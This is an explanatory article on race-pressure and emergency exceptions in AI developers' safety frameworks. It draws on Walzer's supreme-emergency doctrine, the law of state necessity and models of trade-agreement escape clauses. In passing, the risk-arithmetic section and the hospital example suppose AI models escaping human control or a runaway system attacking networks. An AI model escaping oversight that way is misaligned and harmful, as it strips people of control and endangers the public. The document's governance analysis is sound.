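# Emergency and race-pressure exceptions in AI safety commitments

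## What emergency and race exceptions are

An emergency or race exception is a provision that lets a company or government relax its artificial intelligence (AI) safety commitments under certain conditions. Most of these commitments come from the companies that build the most capable models. A company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold a model back until it has safeguards that match those abilities. The exception frees the company from some of that promise if, for example, a rival moves ahead with weaker safeguards. Arms-control treaties have long had comparable exit clauses.

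Developers write such exceptions because a developer that holds back alone may lose customers, staff and political influence to a less careful rival, which then builds the dangerous model anyway. But a promise that lapses whenever rivals race may not restrain anyone, since in a competitive industry some rival is nearly always racing.

Concern about race pressure is as old as the commitments. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could, and that this could increase the risk. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. According to the statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's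 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first of these policies and joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025, doubts that the label fits. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that some companies a little behind the leaders would see a leader's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company would rather race than have everyone hold back, it would not accept an offer of "we will hold back if you will."

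People also disagree about how much a company would lose by pausing alone. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* (2026) argues that the usual case against a unilateral pause leaves out many of its possible effects. Williams and Freund describe one such effect in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A pause, they write, would credibly signal that the company thinks the risks are serious, and it might push others to act. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused before it could show that the danger was high would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm. He objects to promising a unilateral pause in advance, though he allows that one may someday be the best option.

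### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. METR promoted the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", where scaling means making models more capable. METR wanted each developer to state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, how it would test for them, and what it would do if its protections became inadequate. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

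Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise, or if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to do so. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the idea for newcomers.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a tripwire, reached when the model can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophe. He had in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, who would have a substantial chance of success with the model's help, for instance above 10%. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice from it, and may store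 the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who holds the weights may be able to remove the model's restrictions. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development as the model nears the tripwire.

This design is attractive partly because people can accept it without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. People who expect it soon would also expect the safeguards soon, while anyone who thinks it will never arrive is agreeing to little more than some tests. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

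The idea spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, adopted it at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) called for each company to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. In the extreme, the signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. The text contains no exception for what competitors do. However, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as they explain the changes publicly.

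By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Whether a rival's conduct can excuse a developer depends heavily on whether the developer promised to limit absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk that a model or the whole industry poses. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), another GovAI analysis, lists several baselines in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

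The choice of baseline can change whether a model is judged dangerous. Suppose a rival has already released a model that will guide a novice to a weapon, with no working safeguards. A second such model is very dangerous compared with the world of 2023, but it seems to add almost no risk compared with the rival's model, because an attacker could use that one instead. A company that promised low marginal risk relative to rivals' models can therefore drop its safeguards and still claim to have kept its word. One that promised low absolute risk cannot, even though no safeguard on its own model will undo what the rival has done.

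Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating absolute probabilities, and comparisons are easier. But they are troubled by using competitors as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

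Williams and colleagues also point out that some risks add up. If one model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second like it could double the chance. By the same arithmetic, ten such models, each failing independently, would carry a chance of about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) that at least one escapes, although no single company added more than one percentage point. They call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic. Risk can also rise suddenly, because when every company measures itself against its rivals, the least careful developer sets the standard, and one defection can bring down everyone's safeguards at once.

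### Emergencies and races

An emergency exception permits breaking a rule to avert a catastrophe. A race exception permits weaker restraint because a rival is not showing the same restraint. Someone else's recklessness can trigger either exception, so it helps to distinguish them by what breaking the rule is meant to achieve.

An emergency exception lets a developer break its own safety rule when doing so would reduce a danger. For example, a rival's system might be out of control and attacking hospital networks, and the developer might have an unreleased model that could find and close the security holes, but without the required safeguards ready. A race exception lets a developer drop its safeguards to keep up with a rival that has merely released a product with weak ones, which at best leaves the danger unchanged. An emergency exception requires the developer to show that its action would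 help, while a race exception requires it to show only that its restraint no longer helps much or has become too burdensome. Anthropic's policy went from a narrow emergency exception in 2023 to a broader race exception in 2024.

A developer can stretch an emergency exception to cover a race. It may argue that it averts catastrophe by staying among the leaders, since a careful company at the front can do safety research and influence regulation. This argument may have some merit, but it makes almost any competitive setback count as an emergency, and it depends on the developer's favorable judgment of itself.

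METR's 2023 proposal for a race exception had some of the same kinds of restrictions as an emergency exception. A developer could keep scaling if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working for limits on all developers, including itself. Karnofsky's one-sentence "escape clause" from 2024 was much looser. Under it, a developer "may cease adhering to these commitments" if an actor not bound by them is close to building more capable models. He referred readers to METR for fuller wording. By 2026 he thought METR's language about immediate, unacceptable danger went too far, but he still held that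 responsible developers should not slow down alone.

### Two ways to write a race exception

Under a race exception, a company can start with strong safeguards and lower them if competitors do not match them, or start with weaker safeguards and strengthen them only if competitors also do so or the company has a clear lead. Williams and Freund draw this contrast in explaining Anthropic's 2026 revision.

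The two forms would give much the same results if every developer knew exactly what its rivals were doing, but their results differ when evidence about rivals is poor.

| What the developer can establish | "We hold back unless rivals race" | "We hold back only if we lead or rivals are safe too" |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals have equally strong safeguards | Holds back | Holds back |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards and are level or ahead | May relax | Free to proceed |
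| Rivals have weaker safeguards but are well behind | Depends on how near a rival must be | Holds back |
| It cannot tell | Holds back | Free to proceed |

The burden of proof shifts in the last row. Under "unless", a developer that wants to relax must establish that rivals are racing. Under "only if", anyone who wants the developer to hold back must establish that rivals are safe or that the developer leads, and outsiders will seldom have the evidence. Uncertainty is not rare, because developers struggle to settle such questions even about their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that a weapons-related risk was low. Karnofsky reported that more than nine months later, after a randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

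Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed that developers commit to a speed limit on their own progress. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, its paper, allows an exception where keeping the promise would put the developer behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The word "demonstrably" can shift the burden of proof to the developer, who might otherwise need only a suspicion that the competitor is less cautious.

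The "unless" form gives a developer a reason to avoid any finding that would force it to either pause or publicly invoke an exception. Williams and Freund note that developers have an incentive to argue that the marginal risk is small even when it is not. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the capabilities in question, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Under the "only if" form, a developer can admit to a danger without having to stop, which makes its risk assessments more honest but its promise weaker.

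Outsiders may not notice whether a company's commitment depends on what its rivals do. In comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees presenting the company's policy as an explicit commitment, and argued that if it had depended on rivals all along, the company could have said so directly. Another complaint in the thread was that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. This is a fair point about every voluntary framework, including those without a race exception, because the power to rewrite a promise allows more than any exception in it. Karnofsky answers that he never needed the promises to be ironclad, because companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set in public.

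### Six questions to ask of an exception

Six questions bring out most of what matters in an exception, whichever form it takes.

1. **What triggers it?** A rival's plans, a rival's finished model and an imminent catastrophe are very different triggers.
2. **Who decides that it applies?** It could be the chief executive, the board, an outside reviewer or a government.
3. **On what evidence?** The standard may be anything from a belief to a published finding that others can check.
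4. **How much does it permit?** The developer may lower one safeguard a little, or drop the whole commitment.
5. **What duties remain?** METR's proposal, for instance, kept testing in place and added disclosure and lobbying for limits on everyone.
6. **When does it end?** Without an end point, a temporary exception becomes the new rule.

Tarn, an invented company, has a safety framework that contains this clause: "If Tarn believes that another developer is close to releasing a comparable model with weaker safeguards, Tarn may adjust its own safeguards as appropriate. It will announce any such change."

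The trigger is a release that has not happened yet, by any developer, and "close" and "comparable" could mean almost anything. Tarn itself decides whether the trigger has been met, presumably through the same executives who would answer for lost sales, and it needs no evidence beyond what convinces it. "As appropriate" sets no minimum, so Tarn could end up with weaker safeguards than the rival whose weak safeguards excused the change. Tarn's only remaining duty is to announce the change, which it could do months later without mentioning risk. The exception also has no end date, so if the rival repairs its safeguards the following week, Tarn can leave its own as they are.

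A stricter version might read: "Tarn may lower a safeguard only if its board and an independent reviewer both find that another developer has released a model past the same danger threshold with weaker protection, and both publish their reasons. Tarn will keep its own protection stronger than that developer's, publish its estimates of the total risk and its own share, and press for rules that bind everyone. It will restore the safeguard when the other developer's protection catches up or after six months, whichever comes first." All six questions now have an answer, although the reviewer may have trouble finding out what protections the other developer really has.

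Tarn could also reverse the clause: "Tarn will apply its strongest safeguards when it has a clear lead, or when all comparable developers apply them too." The six questions now apply to the restraint instead of the exception. Someone has to find that Tarn has a clear lead, or that all comparable developers apply the strongest safeguards, before Tarn has to apply them, and the sixth question becomes when the restraint begins. If nobody ever makes that finding, Tarn can keep its weaker safeguards indefinitely without invoking an exception.

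## Moral and legal tests for breaking a rule in an emergency

Philosophers and lawyers were debating when a danger is great enough to excuse breaking a serious rule long before AI safety frameworks existed. Their hardest cases come from war and from treaties between states. The best-known philosophical answer is in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and much of the later debate consists of attempts to repair or refute it.

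### Walzer's supreme emergency

Walzer starts from the rule that soldiers may attack other soldiers, and may sometimes hit a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, but may not aim at civilians. He bases this rule on civilians' right to life. They have done nothing to forfeit it, and a good cause does not give an army a claim on their lives. He therefore rejects the idea that the juster side may break more of the rules, which he calls the sliding scale. He accepts that a leader may override the right in extreme cases, but the victims still have it, so the leader still wrongs them.

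The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill. Early in the Second World War, when he ran the British navy, he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway, which German ships used to carry iron ore. He told the cabinet that in a "supreme emergency" legal technicalities should not hold back the countries defending the law. Walzer thinks Churchill was right about Nazism, but that this was not a supreme emergency, because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and Britain was hoping for a quick success, not trying to stave off defeat. Churchill was also giving away a right that belonged to the Norwegians, who had not agreed to join the war. Britain laid the mines on April 8, 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war.

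Walzer compares this with the German chancellor's defence of invading neutral Belgium in 1914. The chancellor pleaded necessity, and Walzer points out that anyone who does so is claiming both that the act is necessary for winning and that winning is itself necessary. Neither claim was true for Germany. The invasion only improved its chances of winning, and Germany would have survived a defeat, though it would have lost territory and colonies.

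A danger counts as a supreme emergency only if it is both near enough and terrible enough. Walzer calls "emergency" and "crisis" "cant words, used to prepare our minds for acts of brutality". He warns that people at war rarely agree on how serious their danger is, so they tend to judge it by closeness alone. His example is Stanley Baldwin, the British politician, who wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that a government with its back to the wall may be facing an indemnity, a loss of face or the murder of millions, which are very different dangers.

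He thinks Britain passed both tests after the fall of France in the summer of 1940. A Nazi victory would have been an immeasurable evil, and it looked close. Bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany, and they could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of attacking planes reached their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The smallest target the bombers could reasonably aim at was a fairly large city.

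Britain loosened its bombing rules in steps. In June 1940 it forbade indiscriminate bombing. After the German raid on Coventry that November, it ordered crews to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 it was ordering them to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories.

Walzer describes the original choice as a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. A leader may make that choice only after studying the case closely, taking the best advice and looking for alternatives, and only if the leader's sense of danger is not "hysterical or self-serving". If another course has a reasonable chance of working, the leader must take it.

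Walzer thinks the excuse no longer held by the summer of 1942. Churchill said that July that Germany's losses to the Soviet Union and America's entry into the war had opened other possibilities. But the bombing grew heavier, and it killed some 300,000 Germans. Most of them were civilians, and most of those civilians died after the emergency had passed. By then the bombing's defenders argued that it would shorten the war, a much weaker claim than that it would prevent a Nazi victory.

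The atomic bomb programme followed a similar course and is the closest of Walzer's cases to a technology race. Scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, urged the United States to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress. Walzer writes that this ended "their own supreme emergency", but the programme continued. Albert Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would never have lifted a finger."

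The United States then used the atomic bomb on Japan. Defenders of the decision argued that the alternative was an invasion that would have killed far more people. Walzer answers that the United States was threatening that slaughter itself, because it would accept nothing less than unconditional surrender. Britain in 1940 could argue that it was preventing something terrible its enemy would do, while the United States was citing harm that it would otherwise cause itself.

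### The leader's guilt, and Rawls's version

In "Emergency Ethics", a 1988 lecture at the US Air Force Academy, Walzer argues that a leader who overrides the rule in a true supreme emergency does the right thing and is still guilty of a crime. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. The leader is guilty because, in Walzer's view, the victims keep their rights. A leader who expects to carry this guilt will be slower to declare an emergency and will have a reason to end it. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer notes that Britain denied Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, the honours it gave its other commanders. He reads this as an indirect way of admitting the wrong.

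Walzer initially set a lower threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that his first article on the subject, in 1973, included the example of a politician who needed to have a suspected terrorist tortured in the hope of preventing an attack. By 1977 he required something close to catastrophe.

The American philosopher John Rawls adopted the exemption in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought it applied to Britain while the country stood alone, because Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy. He was less sure than Walzer about when this period ended, and thought it might have lasted until the Soviet Union beat off the first German assault in late 1941, or even until the Battle of Stalingrad. He was certain the exemption never applied to the United States in its war with Japan.

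Benbaji (2010) notes in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that neither Walzer nor Rawls relies on the fact that the Nazis broke the rules of war. Britain's excuse came from the regime Germany would have imposed after winning, so it would have been just as good against a Germany that fought by the rules. A race exception, by contrast, usually takes effect because the rival has dropped its restraint, whether or not the rival's success would be a disaster.

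### Why should states have an excuse that others lack?

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady defines terrorism as organised violence against noncombatants for political purposes. By that definition, the British bombing was terrorism. Walzer condemns terrorism by groups that are not states, even when they say they have no other means. In *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, Bertram (2005) describes Coady's complaint that Walzer makes allowances for the uncertainty governments face but makes none for other groups. Bertram sees two consistent positions, that everyone may plead supreme emergency or that nobody may. He and Coady both hold that nobody may.

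Another philosopher, Christopher Toner, applies the same complaint to individuals. If a community may kill innocent people to save itself, it is hard to see why one person may not. Yet most people think that someone under attack may not kill a bystander to survive. Toner considers this a serious problem for the doctrine, though not a refutation.

Walzer admitted that he was not sure he could account for the difference. His best explanation is that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. Political communities carry a way of life from one generation to the next, and he ranks their survival and freedom as the highest values of international society.

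Some defenders reply that few claimants would qualify. Lund's *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011) calls the doctrine "tightly cabined" and says it fits the importance Walzer gives to political community. Colaner's *How Just War Theory May Survive* limits the exemption to states that already meet the standards for going to war justly. Coleman's *Even Dirtier Hands in War* (2015) requires the claimant to be a victim of aggression, close to defeat and facing catastrophe.

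These conditions make the excuse rarer but don't really answer Coady's objection. A stateless people facing massacre could meet most of them, and nearly every government at war believes it is the victim. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether the excuse could apply neutrally, so that our enemies could use it too. Anyone who would reject it from an enemy in the same position does not have a general principle.

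### Do the usual justifications work?

The philosopher Daniel Statman accepts for the sake of argument that the exemption is real, but objects to the obvious justification for it, that killing some civilians is a lesser evil than a Nazi victory. Benbaji explains the objection with two imaginary countries. Great&Evil is about to exterminate the people of Small&Decent, which can save itself only with weapons of mass destruction that would kill more innocent people than live in Small&Decent. Most people who believe in the exemption would still allow Small&Decent to use them, so they cannot be basing their judgment on which choice kills fewer people.

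Self-defence fits the intuition better, since a victim may kill ten guilty attackers to save one life. It also explains why the exemption seems not to cover natural disasters. For example, the United States may not redirect an asteroid from New York to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers. But self-defence justifies killing only people who are responsible for the threat, and German street cleaners and children were not responsible for it. Statman concludes that neither justification succeeds.

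Benbaji tries to defend the lesser-evil justification by changing what counts as evil. Benbaji calls a killing dehumanising when the killer believes that the victim has no moral worth and that the killing does good, and holds that such killings are worse than other murders. Preventing them could then outweigh a larger number of ordinary wrongful deaths. If this argument works, it preserves the exemption for cases like Nazism and few others. An accident that killed as many people would involve no such belief, so the argument would give preventing it no extra weight beyond the number of deaths.

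### The view that no emergency is enough

Absolutists hold that no emergency can justify deliberately killing the innocent. Some have religious reasons, such as the Catholic doctrine that people must keep God's command and have faith, which Rawls contrasted with his own view. Others expect leaders to abuse any exception, and the growth of British bombing after 1942 is good evidence for that fear.

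Walzer replies that leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but they may not sacrifice their countrymen. This argument has force when the only alternative to a crime really is the destruction of a people. An absolutist can answer that leaders believe they face that choice far more often than they do, and that a rule must also work when they are mistaken.

Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, takes a position between these two. The ordinary rules already include a proportionality test, which weighs the harm an attack on a military target will do to civilians against what the attack will achieve. When more is at stake, leaders may risk more civilian harm, but they may never aim at civilians. An emergency then changes how the rule applies without suspending it. This would not have satisfied Churchill in 1940, because his bombers could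 not hit military targets, but it suits rules whose requirements are a matter of degree.

The law of war is closer to the absolutists than to Walzer. According to *necessity defence*, a reference page by the International Committee of the Red Cross, humanitarian law allows a plea of necessity only where a rule explicitly says so. Its drafters wrote it for emergencies, so an emergency is no reason to set it aside. The International Court of Justice left one gap in 1996, when it said in an advisory opinion that Benbaji quotes that it could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, which passed on the president's casting vote.

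### Does the act have to work?

Walzer's two tests focus more on the danger than on whether breaking the rule would avert it. A simple calculation shows why the second question matters.

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if a leader keeps the rule and *q* the chance if the leader breaks it. Let *C* be the harm of the catastrophe and *h* the harm that breaking the rule does for certain. A leader who wants only to minimise expected harm will break the rule whenever

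(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *h*.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill a billion people and breaking the rule cuts its probability by one in ten thousand. The left side of the formula is then 100,000 expected deaths, so the formula permits killing 99,000 people for certain. If *C* is replaced by an "immeasurable" evil, any reduction in its probability would justify almost anything. The size of the danger outweighs every other consideration, and nobody can reliably tell a reduction of one in ten thousand from no reduction.

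To block this result, a test has to require that *p* − *q* itself be substantial and supported by good evidence. Walzer partly meets this requirement. He supposes that without the bombing the chance of defeating Germany would have been "radically reduced", though he declines to give numbers and says that a leader can never be sure. Evidence that the bombing would work was weak even then. Lord Cherwell, a government adviser, calculated in 1942 that it could make a third of the German population homeless by the following year, but a group of scientists sharply attacked his figures. A commenter on Bertram's post pointed to a strong case that the raids did little to break morale or cripple war production.

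A leader can act reasonably and still get a bad result. But a sincere belief that something must be done is not evidence that a particular action will help. *q* can also turn out to be higher than *p*. British plans for Norwegian waters were meant to weaken Germany, but they helped provoke the German invasion of Norway.

### Necessity in international law

States sometimes break their legal obligations to each other and plead necessity. The standard statement of when they may do so is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts, and the UN General Assembly annexed its text to a resolution the same year. The article begins with a prohibition. A state may not plead necessity unless its act

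- is "the only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and
- does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

Even a state that meets both conditions cannot invoke the plea if the obligation itself rules it out or if the state contributed to the situation.

The terms "grave" and "imminent" in Article 25 correspond to Walzer's two tests, how terrible the danger is and how near it is. The article's other requirements are stricter or have no clear counterpart in Walzer. According to the commission's commentary, "the only way" rules out the plea whenever another lawful course exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The commentary allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A state's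 own contribution to the emergency defeats the plea only if it was substantial rather than incidental.

One of the commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After attempts to salvage it failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no state protested. The spill was already happening, Britain had tried other remedies, and the bombing could plausibly work.

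A neighbouring article covers distress, where someone tries to save lives in their care by breaking a state's obligation, such as a captain who takes a damaged ship into a foreign port without permission. Under the UN General Assembly text, a state can't use that excuse either if its own conduct produced the situation. It also can't use the excuse if the act is likely to create "a comparable or greater peril". The same condition would have been useful in the wager over German cities.

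### The Danube dams

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, applied these tests in detail in its *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it. It pleaded a state of ecological necessity, arguing that the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and the region's ecology. The Court assessed this plea using an earlier draft of what became Article 25.

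Hungary won on the first point. The Court readily accepted that a state's natural environment can be an essential interest.

Hungary lost because it did not establish an imminent peril. The Court held that a peril is a risk and need not have caused damage yet, but the state must show that the peril exists at the time, and fear of a possible peril is not enough. The Court also read "imminent" unusually, holding that a distant danger can be imminent if it is already clear that it is certain and inevitable. The dangers Hungary cited were long-term and, based on the science of 1989, uncertain.

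Hungary also had other options. It could have treated the drinking water, or added gravel to the river to offset erosion of its bed. Talks that might have changed the project were still going on.

The Court's last finding was that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, because Hungary had helped to bring it about. Hungary knew what was then known about the project's effects when it signed the treaty. It asked to slow the work down in 1983, then agreed in February 1989 to speed it up, about three months before it stopped work.

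Two other general rulings matter for anyone drafting an exception. The first is that a state is "not the sole judge" of whether the conditions for necessity are met. The second is that necessity does not end a treaty and at most excuses a state from performing it while the emergency lasts, after which the duty resumes. Under another of the commission's articles, the state may still owe compensation for the loss it caused, which is about as close as the law comes to Walzer's idea of a leader who remains guilty after breaking a rule in an emergency.

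### A rival's breach and changed circumstances

A state that wants to get out of a treaty can also rely on the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers breach by another party (Article 60) and a fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62). Many arms-control treaties add a "supreme interests" clause that lets a party leave without relying on either article.

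Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose. The rules are tighter for treaties with many parties, but any innocent party may suspend its own performance when another's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since a state that has disarmed is more vulnerable once a neighbour rearms. States cannot use a breach to escape the protections for people in humanitarian treaties, so one side's crimes do not release the other from the ban on harming civilians or prisoners.

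Article 62 applies only if the parties did not foresee the change in circumstances, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot use the article if its own breach produced the change.

Hungary invoked both articles, and the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. In May 1992, Hungary announced that it was ending the treaty because Czechoslovakia was building an alternative scheme that would divert the Danube on its own territory. The court ruled that this was premature, because building the works was not yet a breach and Czechoslovakia did not divert the river until that October. Hungary had also damaged its case by breaking the treaty first. On changed circumstances, the court found that neither the fall of communism nor new environmental knowledge had transformed the obligations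 enough to justify ending the treaty.

But Czechoslovakia also broke the treaty. It took 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water for its own use, which the Court found out of proportion to Hungary's breach. Both governments had broken the treaty, each citing the other's conduct, and it was still in force.

### Could a developer in a race plead necessity?

Walzer and the lawyers were not writing about AI companies, so applying their tests to an AI race relies on an imperfect analogy. Walzer's standard may be too severe, because a developer that lowers a safeguard exposes people to a risk but does not set out to kill them. Still, the people exposed are in something like the position of the Norwegians in 1940, since they did not choose the race and someone else has decided that they should bear its dangers.

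An ordinary race exception would fail most of the tests. Suppose a developer lowers a safeguard because a rival is about to release a comparable model with weak protections. Like the German chancellor, the developer would have to show both that it needs to lower the safeguard to stay ahead and that staying ahead is necessary to prevent something terrible. Lost revenue would not meet Walzer's test or that of Article 25. The rival's planned release, like the unfinished works on the Danube, is a reason for concern but not yet a breach. If the rival never made the same promise, even the release itself would not be a breach.

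The developer would also have to rule out slower remedies, such as warning governments, seeking an agreement or delaying part of its own release, even if these cost more. METR's 2023 proposal came close to this standard by requiring a developer to exhaust other ways of preventing the harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which used the phrase "extreme emergency", belongs to the same tradition. Article 62 would help very little, because race pressure was a known danger when companies made their first promises, so none could call it unforeseen.

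A developer in a race will have the most trouble with the rule that it must not have contributed substantially to the peril. If it hurried out its own models, raised money on the promise of staying ahead and hired its rivals' staff, it helped create the pressure it wants to use as an excuse. Hungary was in a similar position in 1989, when it agreed to speed up work on the Danube dams and then pleaded that the work was dangerous. But everyone in a race contributes something, and what counts as "substantial" is a matter of judgment. If ten equal companies each add a tenth of the pressure, each can say that its own share was minor. Arbitrators have disagreed about a state's contribution in cases over Argentina's 2001 financial crisis. In 2005 a tribunal hearing a claim by the gas company CMS rejected Argentina's plea of necessity, partly because the government's own policies had contributed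 substantially to the crisis. A year later another tribunal, hearing a claim by the energy company LG&E, found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed and accepted the plea for about seventeen months of the crisis.

The bar can also forbid an act that everyone should want if it is applied strictly. Suppose a developer did more than anyone to start the race, and it now holds the only model that can stop a rival's runaway system from attacking hospitals. Its past conduct is a poor reason to let the attack continue. A better answer, close to Walzer's, is that the developer should act and then answer for its part in the danger, including by paying for the harm. This answer is much weaker in an ordinary race, where the proposed remedy is to go faster, because going faster gives the next company the same excuse and so adds to the danger it is supposed to reduce. A leading developer's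 claim that it must race because the race is dangerous is uncomfortably close to the argument for bombing Hiroshima.

A company cannot plead Article 25, which covers only states that break international obligations. It also doesn't need to when it breaks a purely voluntary safety framework, because that is not an internationally wrongful act. If a contract or statute made the framework binding, the company might need an excuse under national law. Some courts recognise a private form of necessity, but a party that relies on it may still have to pay for the damage it causes. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage.

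The moral plea is not much easier for a company to make. Walzer gives political communities a special licence because entire peoples live or die with them, and even that worries him. The bankruptcy of an AI company is not comparable to the massacre of a people. The company can say that it acts for humanity, as Churchill said that Britain acted as one of the "virtual mandatories" of the League of Nations. Walzer commented that Britain was not the actual mandatory. The League had not asked it to act, and nobody has asked an AI company to judge on everyone's behalf when the danger from a rival outweighs the danger from its own model. A government has a better claim to speak for a community, and it could at least plead Article 25 if it broke an AI treaty, but it would still have to explain what it had done to slow the race before joining it.

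## Models of when an exception weakens a promise

Courts and philosophers usually judge a plea of emergency after someone has made it, but whoever drafts a promise has to predict who will use its exception and when. Political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of this problem for trade agreements, and other researchers have modelled races to build a dangerous technology. Together, these models help show when an exception weakens a promise and when it keeps the promise from breaking down.

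### Why trade agreements have escape clauses

Most trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without breaking or leaving the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) asked why governments would want one. In their model, two governments have promised each other low trade barriers. They face a prisoner's dilemma in every period because each is tempted to raise its own barriers. Pressure from domestic firms for protection also varies unpredictably from one period to the next.

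Without an escape clause, each government can keep the other in the deal by threatening to raise its own barriers for good if the other cheats. But this threat has to outweigh the largest temptation to cheat that could ever arise, because a single year in which the temptation is greater ends the agreement.

An escape clause gives a government a third choice. It can raise its barriers for one period, pay a fixed cost *k*, and then resume keeping its promise. It will do this whenever the gain from raising barriers exceeds *k*. The other government tolerates this because it may need the clause itself.

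The clause's effect then depends on the size of *k*. If *k* is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the promise means little. If *k* is above a limit that Rosendorff and Milner call *K*, a government under heavy pressure would rather leave for good than accept it, and the agreement eventually collapses as if it had no clause. Between these extremes, the clause keeps governments in an agreement that they would otherwise break. This works even for governments that care little about the future, provided *k* is low enough. Someone has to check that a government using the clause really accepted *k* and tell the others, which Rosendorff and Milner see as the main job of the international institution.

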